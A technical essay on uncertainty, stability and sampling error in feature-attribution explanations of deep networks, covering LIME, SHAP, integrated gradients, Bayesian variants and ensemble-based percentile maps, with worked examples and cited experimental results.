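# Uncertainty and instability in explanations of deep models: open research questions

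## What an explanation depends on and what can be uncertain about it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that develops methods for showing people why a trained model gave a particular output. People mostly want these methods for deep neural networks, which compute their outputs from very large sets of learned numbers and provide no readable rule. The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that predicts low compressive strength for a sample of concrete. In the attribution, low cement content and below-average age contribute to the low prediction, and a high quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them.

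Attribution scores are usually reported without error bars, although their error can be considerable. They depend on the chosen method and its settings, and on the network, which is only one of many that the same training data could have produced. An attribution is therefore an estimate. To assess how far off it may be, one has to list everything the explanation depends on and then decide what it is supposed to estimate, which people often fail to do.

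### The network and the explainer

A deep network is a chain of simpler functions, called layers:

f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Here x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input and L is the number of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, with weights set by training, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum s. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, s), so positive sums stay unchanged and negative ones become zero. The graph of a ReLU network's output is a surface of flat pieces joined along folds, and much of the trouble with explanations occurs at the folds.

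*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) treats the explainer as a function that takes an input, a model and its own settings, and returns a list of numbers. From here on, we write this function as e(x, f, θ), where x is the input, f is the model and θ is the settings, such as the size of the patch to blank out in an image or the number of random samples to draw. Some methods have random settings, so they can return a different answer each time they are run. Others have fixed settings or none.

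Of the five main methods, all but the plain gradient need a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image.

The gradient is the slope of the output in each feature at the input itself:

eᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Occlusion replaces one feature by its baseline value and records the drop in the output:

eᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Integrated gradients add up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

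eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients because the plain gradient can miss an obvious effect. In their example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the output rises from 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there. Integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

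LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model near x with a linear one. It draws random perturbations z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted regression in which nearby perturbations count for more. With an intercept b, the attribution is the vector of weights w that minimises

Σ exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) · (f(z) − b − w·z′)²

where D is a distance, σ is the kernel width (how far "nearby" reaches), and z′ marks with ones and zeros which features of z are still present.

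Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are features. One adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each brings:

eᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. In the simplest version, all other features take their baseline values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a Shapley-based measure that several earlier methods approximate.

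### A disagreement with nothing uncertain in it

The network f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a single ReLU. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The output is also 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the unit behaves like a logical "and".

At (1, 1), the function has slope 1 in each feature, so the gradient is (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives (1, 1). Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. In each order, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1, so the result is (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients use the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function is flat along the first half of this line and has slope 1 in each feature along the second half, so each feature again gets 0.5.

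LIME can give either answer or anything between them. Suppose it uses all four combinations of present and absent features, each counted once, and D is ordinary distance. The fitted weight of each feature is then 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). A very narrow kernel gives 1, a very wide one gives 0.5, and σ = 1 gives about 0.73. Leaving out the intercept, as Ribeiro and colleagues do in their printed formula, changes the range to between 1/3 and 1/2.

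| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME with intercept, narrow kernel | close to (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME with intercept, wide kernel | close to (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Nothing here is uncertain, because anyone can write the model down in full and do each calculation exactly. The formulas give different values because one measures how much of the output would be lost without x₁, which is all of it, and the other measures what share of the output x₁ should get if the shares must add up to the total, which is half. An error bar could not show which value to use, and averaging the two would give 0.75, which measures neither quantity.

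The table's right-hand column shows where the disagreement comes from. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies exactly on the fold. Between it and the input the model is a plane, so every method that uses a baseline gives the same result there. The gradient is a rate, and multiplying it by the distance of 0.5 also gives 0.5. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a general version of this result for smooth models. It covers any attribution method that satisfies completeness, is linear in the model, gives zero to features the model ignores, and changes only in proportion to changes in the model. Such a method equals the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder bounded by the model's largest curvature. The bound therefore allows these methods to disagree more when the model has greater curvature.

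Two methods that agree on one example may disagree on another, though. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the output equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

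Shapley values for the same prediction can also differ depending on how v(S) is defined. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the baseline version of v(S) with one that averages the model's output over data in which the features in S have their observed values. In one example, the model is f = y², and a second input, x, has no effect on the output. In the data, x = 5 occurs only when y = 5, so learning that x = 5 reveals that y = 5. At the point (5, 5), the averaging version gives both features about 11.25, while the baseline version gives x zero. Someone who wants to know which features carry information about the output might accept the 11.25 for x, but an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable would wrongly conclude that it does.

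Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they trace many disagreements between methods to the choice of value function, reference point, path, perturbations, or rule for passing credit back through the layers. These disagreements are large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but the one-ReLU network shows that methods would still disagree without it.

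### Two kinds of uncertainty about a prediction

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself and cannot. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) illustrate the distinction with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Each recorded toss helps to estimate the coin's bias, which reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the next toss of a fair coin stays unpredictable however many tosses one records.

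A single probability cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since 50 per cent is the right forecast both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nobody knows anything. Researchers therefore often use an ensemble, several models trained for the same task. They measure total uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is largest when the outcomes are equally likely. They take the average of the members' own entropies as the aleatoric part and the remainder as the epistemic part. Suppose there are two models and two classes. If both models give the first class a probability of 0.5, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives that class 0 and the other gives it 1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because each model's own entropy is zero.

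The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the modeller assumes. Sokol and colleagues show a point far from any training data that a linear classifier labels with fairly high certainty, but that a more flexible quadratic classifier cannot label with any confidence. Adding an input feature can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty while increasing epistemic uncertainty, because it may separate classes that used to overlap but makes the model harder to fit.

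Applying the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to explanations has caused some confusion. Chiaburu and colleagues add small random changes to a network's weights to approximate epistemic uncertainty, and to its input to capture aspects of aleatoric uncertainty. Changing the weights is reasonable if the changes resemble what retraining would do. Changing the input is harder to justify, because how far an explanation moves after a small input change depends on the explainer and the model. It reflects randomness in the data only if real measurements carry noise of about that size. Sokol and colleagues also object that definitions used in XAI mix up variation due to the model with variation due to the explainer. It is clearer to keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for what is unknown about outcomes and models, and to use separate terms for how explanations behave.

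### Stability, consistency and faithfulness

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Consistency is how little it changes when the same explainer runs again on the same input and model. Faithfulness is how well it matches what drives the model's output. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) calls stability "continuity" and faithfulness "fidelity", and others call stability "robustness". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also uses "consistency" for the requirement that two models with the same outputs on every input receive the same explanation. Under some frameworks, even different models trained on the same data should receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject that because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, and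 an explainer that hid the difference would be worse.

None of these properties guarantees the others. An explainer that returns (0.5, 0.5) for every input and every model is perfectly stable and consistent, but its output does not depend on the model.

The gradient of the one-ReLU network has a different failing. It is (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.51) and (0, 0) at (0.5, 0.49), although the outputs at these points differ by only 0.01. The gradient is consistent, because it involves no randomness, and it correctly gives the local slope at both points. It is still unstable, because the model's slope changes abruptly between them. Smoothing out the jump would make the explanation more stable but would also hide this change in the model.

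Consistency can also fail on its own. Large inputs have too many feature orders to compute Shapley values over all of them, so practical versions sample some of the orders. With a single random order, the one-ReLU network gives (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chance. If the order stays fixed, a small change in an input near (1, 1) changes the result only slightly, so the explanation is stable. Over many runs with random orders, the results average to the correct (0.5, 0.5). But each run gives all the credit to one feature, and a second run on the same input may give it all to the other.

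### Four things an error bar could refer to

Suppose an explanation gives the contribution of cement as −0.4 ± 0.1. This interval has to be about some quantity, called its target, and researchers use at least four different targets.

**The limit value** is the number that the same explainer, with the same settings, would reach on the same model with unlimited computation. For randomly sampled Shapley values on the one-ReLU network, it is 0.5. LIME's importances depend strongly on the random draws and on the number of perturbed samples, enough to alter the ranking of the top features, according to work by Slack and colleagues cited in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Chiaburu and colleagues found that as they reduced the noise in the input, the variance of LIME's explanations levelled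 off above zero, which they attributed to the method's own sampling. This sampling error shrinks toward zero with more samples, and BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, is one method that puts intervals around it.

Even when the interval for the limit value has shrunk to zero width, a reader can misinterpret that value. With σ = 1 and every combination included, LIME gives exactly 0.73 for the one-ReLU network. The true loss from removing x₁ is 1, so someone who reads 0.73 as that loss is wrong by 0.27, and more sampling would not reduce this error.

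**The best-model explanation.** Here the target is e(x, f_opt, θ), the explanation that the best possible model for the task would receive. Suppose that x₁ equals x₂ in every training example. Then max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), max(0, 2x₁ − 1) and max(0, 2x₂ − 1) fit the data equally well. At (1, 1) all three output 1, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement about the prediction. Their integrated gradients are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the explanation is about as uncertain as it could be even though the prediction is certain. More examples with x₁ = x₂ would not reduce this uncertainty, but a few with x₁ ≠ x₂ could resolve it.

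How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the explanation is for. A materials scientist who hopes to learn about concrete from a network needs to know that explanations of other, equally good networks would identify different ingredients as important. This matters little to someone auditing a single deployed network, because the audit concerns only that network.

**The model's actual reliance** is the hardest of the four targets to pin down. The auditor wants to know what this particular network uses, and an interval around that target would have to include the error of the explanation method itself. Samek and colleagues point out that true explanations are generally impossible to collect, because an expert would first have to understand how the network decides. When a heatmap looks odd, the fault may lie in the network or in the explainer, and you can't tell which by looking at the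 heatmap.

Pixel-flipping tests an explanation indirectly, by removing the pixels with the highest attributions first and measuring how fast the output falls. Samek and colleagues ran it on two image classifiers and found that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest early drop, which then stalled. A picture of a Swiss mountain dog lost most of its score after 10 per cent of its pixels were removed, though it still looked almost intact. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that made the image recognisable as a dog. An explanation can therefore do well on the early part of such a test and still be rather incomplete.

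Measuring how much an output relies on a feature also requires a definition of reliance. For the "and" unit, both 1 and 0.5 are defensible values for how much the output relies on x₁, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau find no consensus on what a correct explanation is. It remains open whether researchers can fix a definition for a given use, such as predicting what happens when someone changes a feature, and then check it. A convincing answer would require a single attribution formula that recovers the mechanism in many networks, each built with a known mechanism.

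**The sources of predictive uncertainty.** The last candidate changes what is explained. Instead of f, one attributes a measure u(x) of the prediction's own uncertainty, and the result e(x, u, θ) shows which features contribute to that uncertainty. These can differ from the features that drive the prediction. For example, a concrete mix could get a low predicted strength because of its cement, while the prediction is uncertain because the mix's slag content is unlike anything in the training data. A chart of e(x, u, θ) is easy to misread as error bars on the attribution of f, but a feature that contributes a lot to the prediction's uncertainty may have a precisely known contribution to the prediction itself. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that LIME works from the model's point predictions and ignores their uncertainty, so a tidy explanation can make a doubtful prediction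 seem more reliable than it is.

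## Sampling error when the model is fixed

The limit value is the easiest of the possible error-bar targets to study, because anyone who can query the model can get closer to it by querying more. An explainer returns the attribution e_N after N random perturbations, and e_∞ is its limit value as N grows. The sampling error is e_N − e_∞. When the network and settings are fixed, two runs differ only in their random perturbations.

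### Why two runs disagree

KernelSHAP, the form of SHAP that works with any model, fits a weighted linear model to random perturbations as LIME does, but with different weights. A perturbation that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the fit has to match the model's output exactly at those two points. A fit to all 2ⁿ subsets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample of the subsets, of which 50 features have about 10¹⁵.

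LIME's explanation can vary between runs even though the network always returns the same output for the same perturbation, because each run may sample different perturbations. For the one-ReLU network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), LIME with an intercept and a very wide kernel gives slopes of (0.5, 0.5), as before, when the sample includes all four combinations of present and absent features. A run that misses (0, 0) gives (1, 1), one that misses (0, 1) gives (0, 1), and one that misses (1, 0) gives (1, 0). Each of these three fits passes exactly through its three points, so the residuals are zero and don't reveal the error.

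*Shapley Values* (2025) points out that sampled KernelSHAP is exact for a linear value function once there are enough distinct perturbations to determine the coefficients. Sampling error therefore depends on how badly a linear model fits the value function, as well as on N.

The disagreement between runs is easy to see on real networks. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used LIME to explain why an image classifier labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of perturbations, and a 20-second limit allowed about 100. Three runs with that many perturbations highlighted noticeably different parts of the photograph.

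### Intervals from a Bayesian regression

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned the regression inside LIME and KernelSHAP into a Bayesian one, and named the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They assume that the model's output on a perturbation z is

f(z) = w·z′ + ε,  ε ~ Normal(0, τ²/π(z))

As before, z′ marks which features are present and w is the vector of importances. The weight π(z) is LIME's kernel in BayesLIME and the KernelSHAP weight in BayesSHAP. Dividing the variance by it lets the fit miss by more on perturbations with low weight. The priors are

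w | τ² ~ Normal(0, τ²I),  τ² ~ scaled inverse-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

Slack and colleagues set n₀ and σ₀² to 10⁻⁶, so the second prior carries almost no information. The first prior shrinks the importances slightly towards zero, but less so as N grows.

The posterior then has a closed form. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the z′, Π the diagonal matrix of weights, and y the model's outputs:

V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹,  ŵ = VZᵀΠy

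s² = [(y − Zŵ)ᵀΠ(y − Zŵ) + ŵᵀŵ] / N

w | τ², data ~ Normal(ŵ, τ²V)

After averaging over τ², each feature's importance has a Student t distribution centred on ŵᵢ with squared scale Vᵢᵢs². The 95 per cent interval is calculated from this distribution without further queries to the model. V shrinks as the number of perturbations grows, while s² measures how badly the linear model fits.

The posterior for ε is a separate t distribution, centred on zero, with squared scale close to s². Slack and colleagues use its density at zero to score the quality of the whole explanation, because a good fit gives a tall, narrow curve.

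The centre ŵ is the same number that LIME or KernelSHAP would compute from the same perturbations, so the Bayesian version adds an interval without changing the explanation itself. Because the network is deterministic, ε represents the nonlinear part of its behaviour rather than real noise. This part need not look like independent Gaussian draws, so whether the intervals work has to be tested empirically.

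### How many perturbations are enough

Slack and colleagues also derive how many more perturbations, G, an interval of a chosen size requires. If each feature is present half the time and there are more than a few features, Vᵢᵢ is roughly 4/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average weight. Setting the standard deviation of an importance equal to W/q, with q = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and solving for N gives

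G = 4s²q² / (π̄W²) − S

where S is the number of seed perturbations already used to estimate s² and π̄. Their theorem describes s² as a sum of squared errors, but the formula works only with the mean defined above.

With S = 200, s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the first term is 4 × 0.05 × 3.84 / (0.5 × 0.0004), or about 3,840, so the explainer needs about 3,640 more perturbations. Slack and colleagues define W as the full width of the interval, but it acts as a half-width in the formula, so the interval here is ±0.02. A full width of 0.02 requires W = 0.01, and halving W quadruples the total to about 15,400.

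They tested the formula on images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations. The required number varied between images from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting, and reached 20,000 at stricter ones, which is a good reason not to use one default for every input. The intervals were about as wide as requested, which confirms that the formula predicts the width of a BayesLIME interval. This result doesn't show whether the interval contains its target.

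When G is too large to afford, one can try to choose better perturbations. Focused sampling starts with a small random set, generates a pool of candidates, and computes for each the variance of the regression's prediction, which is proportional to

(z′ᵀVz′ + 1)s²

It then draws a batch in which high-variance candidates are more likely, queries the model on that batch, refits, and repeats. On ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, the quality score settled within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling. The gain was smaller when Slack and colleagues measured the distance to a reference explanation computed from 10,000 random perturbations. Focused sampling came within 0.1 of that reference after 300 queries, while random sampling took more than 450.

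The model's outputs don't affect how focused sampling ranks candidate perturbations, because V depends only on which perturbations the explainer has already used and s² is the same for every candidate. The procedure therefore fills gaps in the set of perturbations rather than targeting regions where the model is nonlinear.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that the variance also ignores how close a candidate is to the input. Their method, EAGLE, ranks candidates by π(z)·z′ᵀVz′ instead. It needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. That comparison favours EAGLE because its ranking is designed to shrink the posterior. A fairer test is whether repeated runs select the same top five features. Across six datasets, the average overlap between two runs, as a share of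 all features selected by either, was 0.78 to 0.86 for EAGLE and 0.65 to 0.77 for LIME. Another LIME variant beat EAGLE on two of the six. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of such variants, finds no agreed standard for evaluating them and criticises researchers for tending to pick metrics that confirm their own contributions.

### Do the intervals contain the limit value?

Slack and colleagues computed 95 per cent intervals from 100 perturbations and measured their coverage, which is how often they contained the feature importances that the same explainer gave with 10,000 perturbations. Coverage for BayesLIME ranged from 91.4 per cent, on ImageNet pictures of broccoli, to 97.2 per cent, on handwritten 4s. For BayesSHAP it ranged from 87.9 per cent on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, to 98.4 per cent on handwritten 1s. Strong priors could make the intervals poorly calibrated.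 In a grid of settings for the prior parameters n₀ and σ₀², coverage fell to 72.2 per cent at one extreme and reached 100 per cent at others, where the intervals were too wide.

This is good evidence that the intervals capture sampling error in ordinary use. But the same explainer produces both the interval and the value it has to contain, so the test could not detect an error common to both.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested intervals against exact Shapley values, which they could compute because they divided each text into at most eight units. They explained the decisions of text models that return a probability for each option on a list. On unrounded outputs, the 90 per cent intervals of an unbiased version of KernelSHAP covered about 90 per cent of the exact values. When they rounded the probabilities to two decimals, as one commercial interface does, KernelSHAP's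 coverage fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, and that of BayesSHAP was only 31 to 33 per cent. When a model returns 1.00 for the full text and most perturbations, the data no longer show how much any one word contributes. BayesSHAP did much worse than KernelSHAP on the same rounded outputs, which suggests that rounding was not its only problem.

Sampling was also unnecessary for texts this short. Exact enumeration took a median of 64 model runs per decision, compared with 514 for the KernelSHAP configuration that Brom and Weigang used.

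### Where the gains in stability come from

Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53 per cent more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. They measured stability by searching near each of 40 test points for the input whose explanation differed most relative to its distance from that point. The improvement was statistically significant in every case except BayesSHAP on a credit dataset.

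The Bayesian intervals cannot explain this gain, because ŵ is the same as LIME's answer when both use the same perturbations. The difference is that Slack and colleagues used focused sampling for their own methods and random sampling for the others. Their measure also mixes stability with consistency, because each nearby input gets its own random perturbations. Some of the change would have appeared even if they had explained the same input twice. When Chugh and colleagues explained the same input repeatedly, with 500 queries per explanation, BayesLIME's overlap between runs was within about 0.05 of LIME's on every dataset.

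Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result with BayLIME, a separate Bayesian version of LIME. Without prior knowledge, its consistency was indistinguishable from LIME's. It improved only when they gave it an informative prior, such as the average explanation of similar inputs. With one feature and a constant weight c, BayLIME's estimate is

(λμ₀ + αcN·ŵ) / (λ + αcN)

where μ₀ is the prior guess, λ is the confidence placed in it, α is the precision of the linear fit, and ŵ is here the estimate from the perturbations alone. With λ/α = 200, c = 1 and N = 100, the prior supplies two-thirds of the answer. Since the prior is the same in every run, the runs agree more, and they would agree just as well if the prior were wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

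A good prior can add information, though. Zhao and colleagues took two image classifiers with planted triggers, small patterns that cause a deliberate misclassification, and used a detection tool's guess at the trigger's location as the prior. Overlap with the true trigger rose from 0.385 to 0.406 for one classifier and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. These gains are modest, but the guesses were poor, with overlaps of 0.000 and 0.150 on their own.

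Slack and colleagues also asked 31 students and researchers to recognise handwritten digits with the most important regions masked. The error rate was 30.7 per cent when BayesLIME chose the regions and 25.7 per cent when LIME did, which suggests that BayesLIME found somewhat more informative regions. For each of 15 images, they generated several explanations with roughly 3 to 3,000 perturbations, then picked the BayesLIME explanation with the best quality score and the LIME explanation with the best ordinary measure of fit. The study therefore supports using the error term to choose between explanations, although participants never saw an interval.

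### A narrow interval around a poor fit

The intervals that Slack and colleagues call "highly reliable" are reliable for little besides the limit value of a linear fit. The paper proves that the uncertainty about w shrinks to zero as N grows, while the uncertainty about ε converges to the misfit of the linear model. The one-ReLU network at the input (1, 1) is an example. Suppose BayesLIME draws all four combinations equally often and weights them equally. The model as printed has no intercept.

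| Perturbations | Importance of each feature | 95% half-width | Misfit s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.329 | 0.093 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.029 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.333 | 0.009 | 0.29 |

After 100 perturbations, the interval already excludes both the loss from removing a feature (1) and the feature's Shapley value (0.5), and it keeps narrowing around one-third. The misfit stays at 0.29, which is large for an output that never exceeds 1. BayesLIME users should therefore check the error term, s, as well as the intervals, although s is a single number for the whole fit and doesn't identify which importance is misleading.

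In one synthetic experiment, Slack and colleagues found that narrower intervals went with estimates closer to the true importances. Their test function was linear within each quadrant of the plane, so a linear explanation suited it in most places. They concede that BayesLIME may fail where the model is highly nonlinear, and that it is probably vulnerable, like LIME, to attacks that exploit the way it generates perturbations. The intervals also treat the network's weights and its outputs on perturbed inputs as given, even when those inputs are very unlike the training data.

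### Error bounds for Shapley estimates

A poor linear fit is less of a problem for KernelSHAP. When all subsets are included, its coefficients equal the Shapley values even if the model is not linear, so a poor fit only slows convergence to those values.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, make this precise. They show that many estimators, KernelSHAP among them, have approximately the mean squared error

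Var[γ(S)(v(S) − h(S))] / N

Here S is a randomly drawn subset of features, v(S) is the model's output with those features present, and γ(S) corrects for how often the sampling scheme draws S. The function h is a simpler approximation of v, which for KernelSHAP is the best weighted linear fit. Halving v − h everywhere reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of queries.

Much recent work can be read as a search for a better h. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to the regression. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses decision trees, whose Shapley values are cheap to compute exactly, and then queries the real model on a sample to correct what the trees got wrong:

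φ̂ᵢ = φᵢ(h) + (1/N) Σ γ(S)(v(S) − h(S))

With enough samples, this was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the best earlier method on some datasets, though the gain depended on how well the trees fitted. Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, uses a fifth of its queries to find where the stand-in fits badly, then samples more heavily there. It had the lowest error over most of the range of query budgets on six tasks with 16 to 101 features or data sources. Model queries took up most of the running time in the three tasks for which they reported a breakdown, so more elaborate sampling adds little to the total.

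Guarantees for a finite number of queries are also recent. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2025) noted that KernelSHAP lacked strong guarantees of this kind and proposed a variant, Leverage SHAP, that has them. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen et al., 2025) then gave bounds that cover KernelSHAP itself.

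These results are hard to use when each query takes a lot of computation. Musco and Witter's theorem guarantees a regression loss within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of queries of order n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ). For 50 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 10,000 before any constant factor. Liu and colleagues' error formula has a proven guarantee for KernelSHAP from about n log⁴ n queries, which is nearly 12,000 for 50 features, again ignoring constants. Both conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, but neither result provides a guarantee when only 300 queries are possible.

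One way out is to train a cheap stand-in and query only that. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a bound for this case. With M random feature orders and a stand-in that is never wrong by more than ε, every estimated Shapley value is, with probability 1 − δ, within

B√(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2ε

of the true one, where B is the most that adding one feature can change the stand-in's output. For n = 20, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the first term is 0.12 with 1,000 orders and 0.04 with 10,000. If ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.1 however many orders one samples. An interval based on the spread between orders would miss this second term completely. Correcting the stand-in with queries to the real model can remove the bias, but only by paying for those queries.

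People need to decide when to stop sampling. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) stops when the largest standard error is small compared with the range of the estimates, and *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes new bootstrap methods for estimating the variance. Such rules are reliable only if the error estimate is accurate, and the three-perturbation fits to the one-ReLU network show that residuals can be very misleading when there are few of them.

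Researchers do not yet know whether a few hundred queries to a large network can support an interval with the stated coverage, particularly when an algorithm uses earlier answers to choose later queries. ShaplEIG, described by Liu and colleagues, already chooses each subset by how much information it is expected to provide about the Shapley values. A convincing test would use deep networks with inputs divided into about 16 parts. With 16 parts there are 65,536 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all once and compute the exact values. The intervals would have to contain those values at the stated rate for each network separately, including networks that the surrogate model fits badly.

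## How uncertainty about the model changes the explanation

Even an explainer with no sampling error can give different explanations for two equally accurate networks trained on the same data. An interval that accounts for this variation is an interval for the best-model explanation. Building one requires deciding which networks are consistent with the training data and how plausible each is.

### A distribution over explanations

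Bayesian neural networks express that plausibility as a posterior over weights, p(W | D), which is a probability distribution over the weights W given the training data D. With the input and the explainer's settings fixed, each W produces one attribution, R_W(x) = e(x, f_W, θ). The posterior over weights therefore induces a distribution over attributions:

p(R | x, D) = ∫ δ(R − R_W(x)) p(W | D) dW

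Here δ is a distribution with all its probability at zero, so the probability that an attribution falls in some range is the total posterior probability of the weights that put it there. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) used the resulting distribution of attributions to attach uncertainty to explanations of neural networks. A follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), gives the shorter formula ∫ R_W(x) p(W | D) dW. Taken literally, this is only the average attribution, which can be badly misleading.

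Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network, because that requires an integral over all possible weights, so people sample from a substitute. For a deep ensemble, they train several networks from different random starting weights and count each network's attribution as one sample. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, provided it was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Leaving dropout on after training gives a slightly different network for each run of the explainer. The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It draws new weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. Dropout and Laplace samples need no retraining, but Laplace samples stay close to the one trained solution, whereas ensemble members can end up far apart.

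### Percentile maps

The 2020 paper applies this idea to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ] Rⱼ

Bayesian LRP computes an LRP explanation for each of many sampled networks, then takes a percentile of the relevance scores at each pixel. A pixel with positive relevance at the 5th percentile has positive relevance in about 95 per cent of the sampled explanations.

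In one example, a standard image classifier labelled a photograph "castle". Ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a gas lamppost in front of it. In the 5th-percentile map from 100 dropout samples, the castle stayed positive and the lamppost turned negative. Bykov and colleagues then ran pixel-flipping on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs. The 5th-percentile map picked out the most relevant pixels better than ordinary LRP, especially among the first 12 per cent removed. The 50th-percentile map looked almost the same as ordinary LRP.

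The 2021 paper calls the 5th-percentile map the intersection, because it keeps what nearly all sampled networks rely on, and the 95th-percentile map the union. To test them, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographic backgrounds, so that only the digit could help with the classification. They measured how well each map ranked digit pixels above background pixels (0.5 is chance) and what share of its positive relevance fell on the digit. For an ensemble of 100 networks, the results were:

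| Map | Ranking of digit pixels | Share of relevance on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.16 | above 0.99 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 |

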